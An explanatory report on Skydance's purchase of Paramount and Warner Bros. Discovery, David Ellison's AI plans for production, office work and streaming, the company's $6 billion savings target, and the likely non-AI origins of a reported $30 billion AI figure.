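# Skydance's AI plans for Paramount and Warner Bros., and the reported $30 billion figure

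## How Skydance came to own Paramount and Warner Bros.

Skydance is an American film, television and streaming company. It took its present form on 6 October 2026, when Paramount Skydance completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery (WBD). Paramount Skydance owned Paramount Pictures and the CBS network, and WBD owned the Warner Bros. studio, HBO Max and CNN. Skydance's chairman and chief executive is David Ellison, a film producer and the son of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. On 9 November 2026, David Ellison told investors what he expects artificial intelligence to do for the company, and people now cite a figure of $30 billion in connection with his plans.

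Ellison founded the studio Skydance Media, which merged with Paramount Global in August 2025 to form Paramount Skydance. Fourteen months later, Paramount Skydance bought Warner Bros. Discovery (WBD) and shortened its name to Skydance.

### The first takeover: Paramount

*20 years ago, David Ellison's flop as an actor stressed him out* (Sedensky, 2026) dates the launch of David Ellison's company, Skydance, to 2006. That year he acted in *Flyboys*, a First World War film that failed at the box office. Skydance gives its founding year as 2010. It later made films with Paramount, including several *Mission: Impossible* sequels and *Top Gun: Maverick*, which took nearly $1.5 billion worldwide. By mid-2024 it employed about 1,300 people across film, television, animation, sports programming and video games.

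Paramount Global was much bigger than Skydance, but it was in trouble. Its cable channels were losing money and viewers, and it had released only eight new films in 2023. Shari Redstone controlled it through her family company, National Amusements, which held more than three-quarters of the voting shares, according to Grantham-Philips (2024), in *New Hollywood power player David Ellison outlines his ‘essential’ vision for Paramount*. Anyone who bought National Amusements would therefore control Paramount. On 7 July 2024 Redstone agreed to sell. The Ellison family and RedBird Capital, an investment firm that had backed Skydance Media since 2019, would put in $8 billion. They would spend $2.4 billion of it on National Amusements and put most of the rest into Paramount Global. On a call with investors the next morning, David Ellison said Paramount had to become a "tech hybrid".

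Regulatory approval then took a year. The Federal Communications Commission, which oversees US broadcasting, approved the deal on 24 July 2025. Commissioner Olivia Trusty praised its "clear plan to compete with dominant tech platforms" in her *Statement of Commissioner Trusty on FCC Approval of Merger* (2025). Paramount (2025) announced the closing on 7 August, and Ellison became chairman and chief executive.

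### The second takeover: Warner Bros. Discovery

Within months of buying Paramount, Ellison was bidding for Warner Bros., a more successful studio. Warner Bros. accounted for 21% of the US box office in 2025 and Paramount for 6%, according to Sedensky's figures.

WBD had disclosed that it was open to selling all or part of itself, and it first chose Netflix as the buyer. The two signed an agreement on 5 December 2025 at $27.75 a share. Three days later, Paramount Skydance bypassed WBD's directors with a tender offer, a bid made directly to shareholders, of $30 a share in cash. These dates and prices come from Cleary Gottlieb's *Paramount Skydance’s $110 Billion Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery*, a summary by the law firm that advised Paramount Skydance's independent directors. Ellison wanted the whole company, while Netflix wanted only the studio and the streaming service and would have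 left behind the division that held CNN and the other cable channels, which WBD planned to spin off.

WBD's board doubted David Ellison's financing, calling it "illusory" because it relied on an Ellison family trust whose terms the family could change before the deal closed. On 22 December Larry Ellison responded with an irrevocable personal guarantee of $40.4 billion, roughly a sixth of his estimated wealth, as Smith reported in *Billionaire Larry Ellison comes to his son’s rescue* (2025). He also promised not to revoke the trust while the bid was open.

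Despite the guarantee, WBD's leaders continued to back Netflix into the new year, according to ABC News' *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (2026). Paramount Skydance then raised its bid to $31 a share, which WBD's board judged superior, and Netflix declined to improve its own offer on 26 February 2026. Paramount Skydance and WBD signed their merger agreement the next day.

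Reported prices differ depending on whether they include WBD's debt. Paramount (2026) valued WBD's shares at $81 billion and the whole business at $110 billion. The second figure is the enterprise value, which is the value of the shares plus the debt a buyer takes on, minus the company's cash. ABC News put the total at nearly $111 billion. The Ellison family and RedBird backed $47 billion of new share capital, and banks and the investment firm Apollo committed to lend most of the rest.

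In April thousands of actors, writers and directors signed an open letter against the merger, warning of fewer jobs and less choice for audiences. Others in Hollywood, including the director James Cameron, supported Ellison. WBD's shareholders approved the sale on 23 April 2026. State attorneys general later stood in the way, but a judge approved a settlement with them shortly before the closing, according to The A.V. Club's *Paramount's David Ellison recruits current Mattel CEO*. The deal closed on 6 October. Shareholders received just under $31.02 a share, according to Skydance's *Paramount Completes Acquisition of Warner Bros. Discovery*. The amount above $31 was a late fee that Paramount Skydance had promised for every day the deal stayed open after 30 September.

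### Who runs the company and what it owns

Ellison shares the top job with Ynon Kreiz, who had run the toy company Mattel since 2018 and became co-CEO at the closing. Ellison kept the titles of chairman and CEO, and all the businesses report to both men. According to Paramount's *Chairman and CEO David Ellison Announces Ynon Kreiz Co-CEO*, Ellison is responsible for long-term strategy, creative direction, relations with talent, technology and capital allocation, while Kreiz is responsible for day-to-day management and combining the two companies. The AI plan involves both roles. Ellison oversees tools for film-makers, while savings from merged offices and software depend heavily on Kreiz.

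Skydance (2026), in its first letter to shareholders after the merger, divided the business into three segments.

| Segment | Main holdings |
|---|---|
| Skydance Studios | Warner Bros. Pictures, Paramount Pictures, New Line Cinema, DC Studios and Skydance Animation; the television studios of Warner Bros., CBS and Paramount; a library of more than 15,000 films |
| Skydance Direct-to-Consumer | The streaming services HBO Max, Paramount+ and Pluto TV |
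| Skydance TV | CBS, CNN and cable channels such as Comedy Central, Nickelodeon, TBS and TNT |

The streaming services have more than 200 million subscribers in total, and the company plans to sell HBO Max and Paramount+ as a bundle from early 2027. It has also committed to releasing at least 30 films a year in cinemas, each for at least 45 days. That commitment rules out making fewer films, the simplest way to cut production spending, so Skydance would have to spend less on each one.

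### Four financial measures

Skydance has set targets for run-rate synergies, adjusted EBITDA, net leverage and free cash flow, which come up whenever its executives talk about savings or debt. The example of an invented company, Lantern Pictures, shows how these measures are related.

Lantern has just merged with a rival and has two head offices and two accounting systems. Its managers expect to save $5 million a year once they have closed one office and switched off one system. The yearly saving a company expects once every planned change is in place is called its run-rate synergies. If Lantern finishes the work on 31 December, none of the saving appears in that year's accounts, although the managers may have been quoting the figure since January.

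In the year of the merger, Lantern takes in $100 million, spends $75 million on running the business and pays $5 million in severance to departing staff. Its EBITDA, or profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, is $20 million. Depreciation and amortisation are accounting charges that spread the cost of long-lived assets over several years. Although Lantern has paid the $5 million in severance, its managers regard it as exceptional and leave it out, so they report adjusted EBITDA of $25 million.

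At the end of the year Lantern owes $110 million and holds $10 million in cash, so its net debt is $100 million. Net leverage is net debt divided by a year's adjusted EBITDA. Lantern's is $100 million divided by $25 million, or 4.0. Its managers could get a more flattering ratio of 3.3 by adding the $5 million of expected savings to earnings before any savings are made, and dividing by $30 million instead. Paramount Skydance used this method in February 2026, when it forecast a ratio of 4.3 at closing "on a synergized basis".

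Free cash flow is what Lantern has left to repay its lenders. It must subtract $5 million of severance, $7 million of interest, $2 million of tax and $3 million of capital investment, such as cameras and servers, from the $25 million, which leaves $8 million. In the second year, the severance is over and the savings raise adjusted EBITDA to $30 million. Interest and investment stay the same, tax rises to $3 million, and free cash flow is $17 million. If Lantern uses all of it to repay debt, net debt falls to $83 million and net leverage to about 2.8.

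If Lantern bought an AI tool that saved $1 million a year in wages and cost $1 million a year in licence fees, none of these results would change. A claim about savings from AI should therefore include the cost of the AI.

### What Ellison promised about technology in 2024 and 2025

Generative AI models produce text, images, video, sound or computer code from instructions and examples. Developers train them on very large amounts of existing material, and the models can then turn a written request into something new. Streaming services often use AI to pick a viewer's next programme too, but that software selects from a catalogue and need not create anything.

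Visual effects (VFX) are images that artists make or alter by computer and combine with filmed footage. Artists may add a dragon, extend a street beyond the edge of the set or paint out a stuntman's safety wire. Much of this work is slow and done shot by shot, which makes it an obvious place to try generative AI.

On the call of 8 July 2024, Ellison argued for a "tech hybrid", saying that technology companies had moved into media with great success and that a media company therefore had to acquire their skills. Most of his proposals concerned streaming. According to the transcript that Paramount Global (2024) filed with the US securities regulator, he planned to rebuild Paramount+, improve its recommendations so that subscribers watched more and cancelled less, upgrade its advertising technology, and combine the streaming services' cloud computing.

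Ellison's one example for production was a system that Skydance Animation had built with Oracle, which he called Studio in the Cloud. It moved animation work from a studio's own computers to rented ones. Skydance Animation had made part of *Spellbound*, an animated film for Netflix, this way, and Ellison said that it had cut costs significantly. He gave no figure, and the saving he described came from cloud computing, not AI. He said he would extend the system to other productions and "also utilize artificial intelligence tools to enhance creativity and drive production efficiencies", but he said nothing more about AI in film-making. His only concrete example of AI was a camera system that the games division had built to make gameplay look like a film scene.

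Two accounts made the promise sound slightly bigger than it does in the transcript. Grantham-Philips wrote that the company would continue to use *generative* AI to boost efficiency. MIDiA Research's *Why the ‘New Paramount’ is placing AI creation at is core* said Ellison presented AI as a way to "turbocharge" content growth. Neither word appears in the transcript, but both may come from the slides Ellison was also using.

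A year later, on the day the Paramount deal closed, Ellison (2025) was more specific in *A Message From Our Chairman and CEO*. He promised a "tech-forward company" that would run on a single technology platform for the first time and spend less on technology as a result. His example of AI was localisation (dubbing, subtitling and adapting programmes for other countries), which he said could bring shows to new language markets "overnight". He also wrote that technology "is not—and never will be—a replacement for human creativity". Neither the 2024 call nor this letter included a budget for AI.

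In a letter to shareholders dated 10 November, Paramount (2025) committed to putting its streaming services on one back-end system by the middle of 2026 and the whole company on one system for finance and administration by early 2027. It also raised the savings target for the Paramount merger from $2 billion a year to at least $3 billion. Its plans for AI were less specific. The company was "exploring" how to use AI in recommendations, and expected AI and other automation to streamline shared office work.

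Oracle was an obvious supplier for all this, given the family connection, but Paramount Skydance spent little with it at first. The company had paid Oracle $2 million for software support and database licences since the August closing, according to TheWrap's *Paramount Posts Q3 Loss of $257 Million in First Earnings Post-Skydance Deal*. On the third-quarter results call, Ellison described AI as "a tool for artists to be able to iterate more quickly" and said he wanted the company to be a leader in the technology.

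## What Ellison said in November 2026, and where the $30 billion figure comes from

By November 2026 Ellison was claiming much more for AI than he had a year earlier. On 9 November Skydance held its first results call since the merger. Ellison gave a short opening statement, then took analysts' questions with Kreiz and other executives. The quarter had ended before the merger, so the results covered only Paramount Skydance. Its revenue was $7.03 billion, up 5% from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Skydance Reports $87 Billion in Gross Debt After Warner Acquisition* (2026). Much of the call was about the merged company, its debts and its plan to save at least $6 billion a year.

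### The "creative unlock"

In remarks on AI quoted in *AI Slop War* (Strange, 2026), Ellison began by saying there would always be a premium for "truly handcrafted storytelling" in a world of "AI slop", a dismissive name for poor material mass-produced with AI. He pointed to the summer box office and rising viewing on Paramount+. Those results show that audiences still pay for films and series made mostly in the usual way, but not how they would respond to good work made with AI. Ellison also expected famous characters and film series to become more valuable, and repeated that AI would "never be a replacement" for artists.

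Ellison said AI would reshape the business "significantly". Skydance had been developing AI tools, he said, and although it was "early days", the signs were that content would become easier to produce and projects across the company would speed up, but he gave no measurements.

He then turned to production and said, in the sentence that made the headlines, that AI "really has the potential to be the biggest creative unlock in modern history". GamesRadar+'s *After ousting James Gunn, Skydance boss says AI could become* quotes the same sentence with "I think" in front of it, crediting The Verge. Ellison supported this forecast by comparing AI with the arrival of computer graphics in the early 1990s, which he expected AI to surpass.

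Ellison's next example shows what he meant by an unlock. He said that James Cameron made *The Terminator* in 1983 for $4 million, and that the same film, shot for shot, would now cost $60 million to $70 million. Few studios would risk that much on a new director with an original idea and a leading man who, like Arnold Schwarzenegger at the time, was not yet a star. If AI tools lowered the budget, a studio would lose less when such a film failed, so it could afford to approve more films like it.

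The argument has two steps, and either could fail. First, AI must make films much cheaper to produce. US consumer prices have roughly tripled since 1983, so inflation alone would take $4 million to about $13 million. Most of the gap Ellison described must have causes other than inflation, and AI would help only with those it can affect. Second, Skydance must choose to put the savings into riskier films rather than keep the money and repay its lenders. Ellison's opening statement gives some reason to doubt that it would. According to 中金在线's *Skydance(SKYD.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese summary and translation of the call, he said Skydance would be more selective about which projects it approved, as Paramount had been. A more selective studio can still back original films, but it will not do so merely because they have become cheaper.

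### Three uses for AI, and no budget

Ellison expects AI to make films and series easier to produce and to lower their budgets. He also expects every department to use AI tools in its office work and get more done as a result. In the streaming product, he expects AI to tailor sign-up and the company's efforts to keep subscribers, and to improve search and discovery.

The summary by 中金在线 adds two examples from inside the company: computer programming, and ordering from and paying suppliers. It also reports that Skydance managers will use the expected return on each investment to decide what to spend and whether to build a tool themselves or work with a partner. Skydance may therefore have no single AI budget, with costs split among the technology department, individual productions and the departments that use the tools.

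No known account of the call includes a budget for AI. Skydance published a letter to shareholders the same day. Its opening page of highlights includes targets for savings and net leverage, but none for AI spending.

Trade reporters connected Ellison's AI plans with very large sums, but these were sums that Skydance owed or hoped to save, not what it would spend on AI. Lang (2026), in *Skydance Bets On AI To Help Reduce Its $87 Billion Debt Burden*, linked the plans to the company's gross debt and the $6 billion of yearly savings. A month earlier, Barmack (2026), in *David Ellison’s AI Plan*, had put the debt at $80 billion and argued that, with so much to repay, the company would start using AI in the back office. In both articles, the debt is a reason for using AI.

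### Two other figures of $30 billion

No known trade report, company statement or regulatory filing links the $30 billion figure to AI. The claim is unsupported, with no identified source, time period or list of what the money would buy. Paramount Skydance did use the same figure for two other things, either of which could have caused the confusion.

The $30 billion figure more likely comes from a forecast of content spending, which covers making and licensing films, series and sports. Ellison spoke at FII Priority, a conference in Miami, in late March 2026, before WBD's shareholders had voted on the merger. According to Zol FM's *Paramount proyecta invertir 30 000 millones dolares en contenido*, a Spanish-language news report, he projected that the merged company would invest $30 billion in content, and compared this with about $22 billion at Disney and nearly $20 billion at Netflix. The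 Disney and Netflix figures are yearly, and his other projections for the merged company used 2026 as their reference year, so the $30 billion was almost certainly yearly too.

In Miami, Ellison also called AI a key tool for artists and said it would have a significant effect on the media. The Zol FM article is only a few paragraphs long, and it opens with the $30 billion investment and closes with AI. Someone retelling it from memory, or software summarising it, could easily conflate the two. This is a guess, because no known text shows anyone making the mistake, but it would explain the amount, the link with Ellison and the idea that the money is an investment.

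The other possible source of the figure is a revenue forecast. In November 2025 Paramount Skydance told investors to expect revenue of $30 billion in 2026, according to AllMind AI's *PSKY Q3 2025 Earnings Transcript*. Ellison also talked about AI on that call, and AllMind AI's summary, which begins with the $30 billion, lists "Artificial Intelligence" among its topics. But mistaking money the company expects to receive for money it plans to spend would be a bigger error than misreading the Miami report, where a reader would only have to mistake what the spending was for.

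The November 2025 forecast came with some new spending, but most of what is known about it has little to do with technology. Paramount Skydance promised to invest more than $1.5 billion extra in programming for 2026. PPC Land's *Paramount reports third quarter earnings with streaming growth targets* lists what this included: a seven-year contract for the UFC's mixed martial arts events, an agreement with Zuffa Boxing, and long deals with the creators of *South Park* and with the Duffer Brothers, who made *Stranger Things*.

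Content spending will include some spending on AI, so part of the $30 billion could go to it. For example, if a visual effects company uses generative AI on a Warner Bros. film, the studio will count the company's bill as a cost of the film. But the $30 billion also has to cover casts, crews, sets, scripts, sports rights and licences for other companies' programmes, and Skydance has not indicated how much would go to AI.

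### The $40 billion content spend

A higher figure appeared in October. On the day the merger closed, Ellison and Kreiz invited reporters to the Paramount lot in Los Angeles to hear their plans. Cheng, Taylor and colleagues (2026) put the new figure in their headline, *Over 30 Movies, a $40 Billion Content Spend and So Much Debt*, which does not give a time period for the spending.

The $30 billion is probably a yearly amount. The Ankler's *David Ellison's Promise to Outspend Netflix and Disney* (2026) describes Ellison's pitch at the launch that Skydance would spend more on content than either Netflix or Disney while producing about 190 series and 30 films a year. Media companies normally compare content budgets by the year, as Ellison had done in Miami.

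Spending $40 billion a year on content is hard to reconcile with what he said in Miami, though. He projected revenue of $69 billion and EBITDA of $18 billion for the merged company, which implies running costs of about $51 billion. Spending $30 billion of that on content would leave $21 billion for marketing, offices, technology and everything else, while spending $40 billion would leave only $11 billion. The difference need not be an error, because studios pay for a film while they are making it but spread the expense over several years in their accounts, so the cash they spend in a year can exceed the cost they report. The October figure may also include items that the March one left out, such as some sports rights. Skydance has given no known explanation of how $30 billion became $40 billion in a little over six months.

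At the launch, Kreiz described this money in a way that may help explain the confusion with AI. "Content is a spend, but you can also see it as an investment," he said, as quoted by The Ankler. Film executives often call content spending an investment, since a successful film can earn money for decades. But this company also keeps promising to become a technology company, so a reader may well assume that the investment is in technology.

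### Whether Skydance could spend $30 billion on AI

To help judge whether the unsourced $30 billion figure is plausible, the table compares it with amounts the company has forecast or set as targets.

| Measure | Amount | How $30 billion compares |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of Paramount Skydance alone, forecast for 2026 | $30 billion | One full year |
| Revenue of the merged company, as Ellison projected it in March 2026 | $69 billion a year | About five months |
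| Free cash flow target for 2030 | At least $10 billion a year | Up to three years |
| Savings target for the merger | At least $6 billion a year | Up to five years |
| One-off cash cost of achieving those savings | $4 billion | Seven and a half times as much |

The free cash flow target is the most useful comparison, because the same money has to repay the debt. The company has not promised investors any free cash flow for 2026 or 2027. It forecasts a net outflow of cash in 2026. For 2027, 中金在线 reports a preliminary forecast that cash flow will at least break even after that year's merger costs. Until net leverage falls below 3.0, which Skydance expects by the end of 2029, any cash left after reinvestment in the business and the current dividend will go to lenders. AI could count as reinvestment, but the company would need a source of funds for an extra $30 billion in those years.

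Borrowing another $30 billion would raise gross debt from $87 billion to $117 billion and undo the company's plan, promised to investors, to bring net leverage down to 3.0. Even on the $18 billion of EBITDA that Ellison projected in Miami, the new loans would add about 1.7 to that ratio.

The sum is less extreme when spread over a longer period. Over five years, $30 billion would be $6 billion a year, which would cancel out the minimum target for merger savings. Over ten years, it would be $3 billion a year, or up to 30% of the free cash flow that Skydance hopes to have in 2030. That might be ordinary for a very large technology company, but it would be among Skydance's biggest commitments, and one would expect executives to mention it when asking investors to trust their forecasts.

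Skydance could reach a large total by counting money it would have spent anyway. For example, it might count a film's entire budget as AI spending because the crew used AI for some of the effects. Such a figure would show how widely the company used AI, but not how much the AI cost.

### What Skydance has disclosed about technology spending

No published technology budget for the merged company is known, so it is unclear how much money is available for AI. The figures Skydance gave on the November call concern savings and the cost of achieving them.

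The company expects at least $1.4 billion of its yearly savings to come from technology. To save that much, the two companies together must have been spending more than $1.4 billion a year on technology, though the target doesn't show how much more. Skydance wants to lower that total, and a large new AI budget would raise it unless AI replaced other costs.

Skydance expects to pay $4 billion to achieve its savings, which gives a better idea of scale. According to 中金在线, between $1.5 billion and $2 billion of that will fall in 2027. The money has to cover the whole savings plan, including offices, marketing, purchasing and technology, so AI tools for office work could account for only part of it. Tools for film-makers could come out of production budgets instead, so Skydance's total spending on AI could exceed $4 billion. But the supposed $30 billion AI budget is more than seven times the cost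 that executives have disclosed for reorganising both companies.

More detail should follow within months. Skydance has promised that before its next results call it will publish pro forma accounts, which show past results as if the two companies had already merged. It will give a full forecast for 2027 on that call and plans an investor day in the first half of the year.

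## AI in the $6 billion savings plan: offices, software and streaming

Skydance has promised investors at least $6 billion in annual savings within three years, divided among four types of cost. Most of the planned measures are standard for a merger, such as closing duplicate offices and buying from fewer suppliers. Executives also expect AI to take over some administrative work and speed up software development, but Lang notes that they have not specified how much of the $6 billion it will contribute. In streaming, they hope AI will help keep more subscribers, and any revenue from that would be in addition to the $6 billion.

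### Where the savings should come from

The table combines Lang's account of the savings with estimates of the merged businesses' 2026 spending. The estimates come from EconoTimes' *Skydance Lays Out Four-Part Plan for at Least $6 Billion in Savings* (2026).

| Category | Minimum yearly saving | Spending in 2026 | Size of cut | Merger measures | Role given to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations and property | $2.2 billion | $8 billion | 28% | Combine departments, remove overlapping jobs, give up office space | Administrative work |
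| Technology | $1.4 billion | $4 billion | 35% | Combine streaming and computer systems, merge technology teams | Coding tools |
| Contractors and suppliers | $1.4 billion | $9 billion | 16% | Use fewer suppliers, negotiate cheaper contracts | None named |
| Marketing | $1 billion | $5 billion | 20% | Combine advertising campaigns, spend less on promotion | None named |

Across the four categories, Skydance would save $6 billion out of $26 billion, or 23%. The actual cuts must be larger, because the $6 billion is what should remain after the company reinvests some of the savings. The size of this reinvestment is unknown, and it is unclear whether it includes fees for AI tools. If it does, the target already accounts for them.

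中金在线 reports that Skydance expects to be saving at 30% of the $6 billion yearly rate by the end of 2027 and 70% by the end of 2028. These are the rates reached at the end of each year, so if savings rose steadily from zero to $1.8 billion a year during 2027, they would add only about $900 million to that year's profit.

*Skydance Plans to Cut $6 Billion in Costs After Swallowing Warner Bros* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Skydance has identified more than $30 billion of yearly content spending that it wants to use better, but has set no savings target for it. Added to the $26 billion in the table, that makes about $56 billion, which fits the company's total expense base of "more than $50 billion". This strengthens the case that the $30 billion people associate with Ellison's AI plans is content spending.

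If AI made films and series cheaper to produce, it would reduce that content spending. Lang reports that Ellison indicated the company's forecasts do not yet include those savings. Skydance could therefore save the planned $6 billion without them.

### AI in the office

The largest target, $2.2 billion, covers head-office departments such as finance and personnel, along with the buildings they occupy. Skydance plans to remove layers of management, move support work to cheaper locations or teams, and have one department serve several businesses, according to EconoTimes. It will give up offices but keep its production lots. Little of this requires AI, because a merged company can eliminate duplicate departments, such as a second payroll department, without it.

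AI would take on some of the remaining work. Executives have named paying suppliers as one use. Software for this job typically reads an invoice, finds the matching order and compares the price and quantity. If they agree, it approves the payment. Otherwise, it passes the invoice to a person. Film companies receive bills from caterers, camera-hire firms and many other small suppliers, so they have plenty of this work to automate.

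Such software is most useful when all the orders and bills are in one system, and Skydance was still some way from that when the merger closed. Paramount Skydance had been moving to Oracle Fusion, a software package for finance, purchasing and staff records. In August 2026 Andrew Gordon, its chief strategy and operating officer, said the move would "essentially be complete" by the end of 2027, according to *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). He may have had a later stage of the work in mind, but his date is most of a year after the early-2027 deadline the company had given shareholders. The company gave both dates before the merger, which added WBD's systems.

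Even Skydance may struggle to work out how much of its savings come from AI. Suppose that each of the two companies has 100 people processing bills, and that merging the teams would reduce the work by 30% and AI would reduce it by 25%. If the merger comes first, it removes 60 jobs, and AI then removes 35 of the remaining 140. If AI comes first, it removes 50 jobs, and the merger then removes 45 of the remaining 150. Either way 105 people are left, but AI accounts for 35 of the cuts in the first case and 50 in the second. A company that wants to impress investors with its technology can truthfully report the higher number.

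### AI in programming

On the August call, Ellison said AI had made programming about 50% more efficient on average, in terms of how fast programmers could revise and complete projects. He did not explain how this was measured or which projects it covered. As a chief executive's estimate, it is much weaker evidence than a trial comparing similar projects done with and without AI. The figure could mean either 50% more work in the same time or the same work in half the time.

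Even if the figure is right, the effect on costs would be much smaller than 50%. Skydance has not disclosed what it pays programmers. If they account for $1.2 billion of the $4 billion technology bill and do 50% more work in the same time, the same work would take two-thirds as long, and the company could save $400 million a year. But programmers also decide what to build, check one another's work and sit in meetings. If they spend half their time writing code and AI speeds up only that half, their total working time falls by a sixth. That would save $200 million a year before the cost of the tools, or about a seventh of the $1.4 billion target.

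Skydance would save this money only if it employed fewer programmers or paid contractors less. It has an unusual amount of software to combine over the next few years, so it may prefer to keep its programmers and finish earlier. Suppose a duplicate system costs $100 million a year to run, and AI tools let the company switch it off six months early. The company would save an extra $50 million once, and after that the same $100 million a year it would have saved without AI.

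### A low and a high estimate of AI's share

The company's disclosures are consistent with very different estimates of how much of the savings would come from AI. The low estimate below assumes that AI provides 5% of the corporate savings, 10% of the technology savings, and nothing elsewhere. The high estimate assumes 30% and 50%, plus 10% of the savings on suppliers and marketing, where AI might compare contracts or produce versions of an advertisement. These percentages are assumptions chosen to show the range.

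| Category | Target | AI's part, low | AI's part, high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate operations and property | $2.2 billion | $110 million | $660 million |
| Technology | $1.4 billion | $140 million | $700 million |
| Contractors and suppliers | $1.4 billion | $0 | $140 million |
| Marketing | $1 billion | $0 | $100 million |
| Total | $6 billion | $250 million | $1.6 billion |

AI would provide about 4% of the $6 billion in savings on the low estimate and 27% on the high one, with the rest coming from ordinary merger measures. To reach the high estimate, AI would have to save $700 million in technology. That is well above the $400 million in the more generous programming example, so AI would also have to reduce other costs, such as testing software and answering employees' requests for help.

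Marketing shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of better tools. On the August call, Dennis Cinelli, the chief financial officer, said each dollar of film marketing was bringing in 11% more at the box office than in 2025. He credited a more disciplined use of data in choosing, marketing and distributing films, and did not mention AI. If the improvement lasted, the studio could earn the same box office with 10% less marketing, which is half the cut Skydance wants across its marketing budget. But the studio released different films in the two years, and a popular film earns more per marketing dollar however well the studio plans its campaign.

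### How the earlier $3 billion programme turned out

Ellison's managers have some experience of cutting costs after a merger. In November 2025, Paramount Skydance raised its savings target for the Paramount merger to at least $3 billion a year. It expected to reach more than $1.4 billion by the end of that year, add $1 billion in 2026 and finish by the end of 2027, according to PPC Land (2025). That implied about $2.4 billion by the end of 2026. By August 2026 the company expected more than $2.7 billion, and Ellison repeated that figure in November.

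The programme is therefore running ahead of schedule, by about $300 million a year, but it is not finished. Ellison told investors in November that Paramount would beat its original $2 billion target by 50%. The expected rate at the end of 2026 is about 35% above that target, and the rest is still a forecast. These are the company's own figures, though its profit forecast gives them some support. In August Paramount raised its estimate of adjusted EBITDA for 2026 to between $3.8 billion and $3.9 billion without raising its revenue forecast, and Cinelli said part of the improvement came from cost savings.

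Most of the savings that executives have described came from reorganisation, including layoffs. Gordon said the company had put its cable and broadcast channels under one management team, combined most of its film and television studios in one unit, and centralised shared services. When an analyst asked him for the largest savings still to come, he named the move to Oracle Fusion, the merger of the streaming systems and lower cloud-computing bills, together worth roughly $200 million. He said another $100 million would come from facilities, professional services and marketing, and did not mention AI.

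This record makes the $6 billion target more believable, but it is not evidence that AI can deliver a large part of it. The new savings also look more expensive to achieve than those in the Paramount programme. Skydance expects one-off costs of $4 billion to save $6 billion a year, or 67 cents per dollar of yearly savings. For the Paramount programme, PPC Land reports costs of about $800 million in 2026 and $400 million to $500 million in 2027, or roughly 40 cents per dollar. The company also expected to spend several hundred million dollars in late 2025, which reduces the difference but does not eliminate it.

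### Joining the streaming services

A streaming service has to log subscribers in, charge them, store video in several formats, check which countries it can show each title in, choose advertisements and record where each viewer stopped. Engineers call the software and computers that do this a technology stack, and a company with two stacks pays for most of these jobs twice.

In 2025 Paramount Skydance ran three streaming services on separate systems, according to AdExchanger's *Paramount Skydance Merged Its Business* (2025). Paramount+ and the smaller BET+ sell subscriptions, while Pluto TV is free and earns money from advertising. The company planned to move all three to one technology stack by the middle of 2026, according to AllMind AI. It moved Pluto TV's website on 30 June and planned to move the rest of its own apps by the end of the summer. Ellison said in November that Pluto TV was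 on the Paramount+ platform and that this phase was largely complete, so the company was at most a few months late.

He had warned in August that joining the services would only get the company "to the starting line". The company had inherited technical debt, meaning old or hastily written software that makes every later change slower. The three services also kept their data apart, so Paramount+ could not use what someone watched on Pluto TV to recommend shows. Shared systems solve this problem and let programmers improve one product instead of three.

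Skydance will turn next to HBO Max, which it will start selling in a bundle with Paramount+ in early 2027. It hasn't announced a price. Skydance can sell the two services together while they still run on separate systems. *Paramount Swings to $73 Million Profit in Q3* (Manfredi, 2026) reports that it also plans to put them on the same back end, the part of the system that viewers don't see, within a year of the merger's closing. That means by October 2027. Ellison called the bundle a step towards a fully unified product, but there is no known date for a single app to replace both.

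A year would be quick, since the work on Pluto TV and BET+ took about 18 months, according to 中金在线, but management expects AI tools to speed up the next move. AI can help programmers understand old code, rewrite it for a new system and write tests to check that it still works. The team's recent practice and a platform that already serves several products may matter as much as the AI.

HBO Max is much harder to move. HBO and HBO Max account for roughly 121 million of the 203 million subscriptions that Skydance counts across its paid services, and each one has payment details and a renewal date. If a Pluto TV viewer can't log in one evening, the company loses some advertising, but if an HBO Max subscription fails to renew, it may lose a customer. To limit that risk, engineers usually run the old and new systems side by side and move customers in batches. Coding tools can shorten the preparation,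 but they do less to shorten a cautious move. A slower move also delays savings, because Skydance can't stop paying for the old system until the last customers have left it.

A lawsuit is another risk. *Skydance Sued Again* (Manfredi, 2026) reported on 13 November that a group of consumers had refiled an antitrust case asking a court to undo the merger. The complaint challenges both the $6 billion of cost cuts and the plan to combine Paramount+ and HBO Max.

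### Using AI to keep subscribers

Streaming subscribers can usually cancel at any time, so a service has to replace those who leave before it can grow. Skydance hopes better recommendations, search and sign-up will lead fewer subscribers to cancel.

A recommendation system usually starts with what people have watched, abandoned and searched for. It uses patterns across millions of accounts to estimate how likely each viewer is to enjoy each title, and puts the most promising ones at the top of the screen. Newer language models can also improve search. If a viewer asks for a funny heist film suitable for a ten-year-old, the model can match the request to film descriptions that contain none of those words. At sign-up, the service can choose which programme to advertise and which plan to offer. Later, it can look for subscribers who are watching less and suggest a new series or a cheaper plan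 before they cancel.

In August, Ellison imagined more ambitious ways to keep fans interested, such as a child having a ten-minute conversation with a *PAW Patrol* character powered by a language model, or a *Star Trek* fan creating a five-minute scene on the bridge of the *Enterprise*. He presented these as future possibilities and gave no launch date. They would cost more to run than ordinary recommendations because every conversation or clip uses computing power. Skydance has reportedly hired Barak Turovsky to lead its consumer AI work, but that report still needs confirmation.

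A small change in cancellations can be worth a lot of money. Paramount+ had 82.2 million subscribers at the last count and took in $2.134 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to SmartArena's *Skydance vykázala štvrťročné tržby 7,03 mld. USD bez Warner Bros. Discovery* (2026). That is about $8.65 per subscriber per month, including advertising. The cancellation rate is not public, but if 5% of subscribers leave each month, Paramount+ loses 4.11 million a month and must sign up as many to keep its total steady. At that rate, the average subscriber stays for 20 months (1 ÷ 0.05) and brings in $173.

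Now suppose that AI lowers the monthly rate to 4.5% while sign-ups stay at 4.11 million. The number of subscribers at the end of each month is:

subscribers at the start × (1 − 0.045) + 4.11 million

In the first month, 411,000 fewer people leave. Most of them stay the following month too, so the gain accumulates.

| | 5% cancel each month | 4.5% cancel each month |
|---|---|---|
| Average stay | 20 months | 22 months |
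| Revenue from an average subscriber | $173 | $192 |
| Subscribers after one year | 82.2 million | 86.1 million |
| Extra revenue in the first year | None | About $240 million |
| Subscribers in the long run | 82.2 million | 91.3 million |

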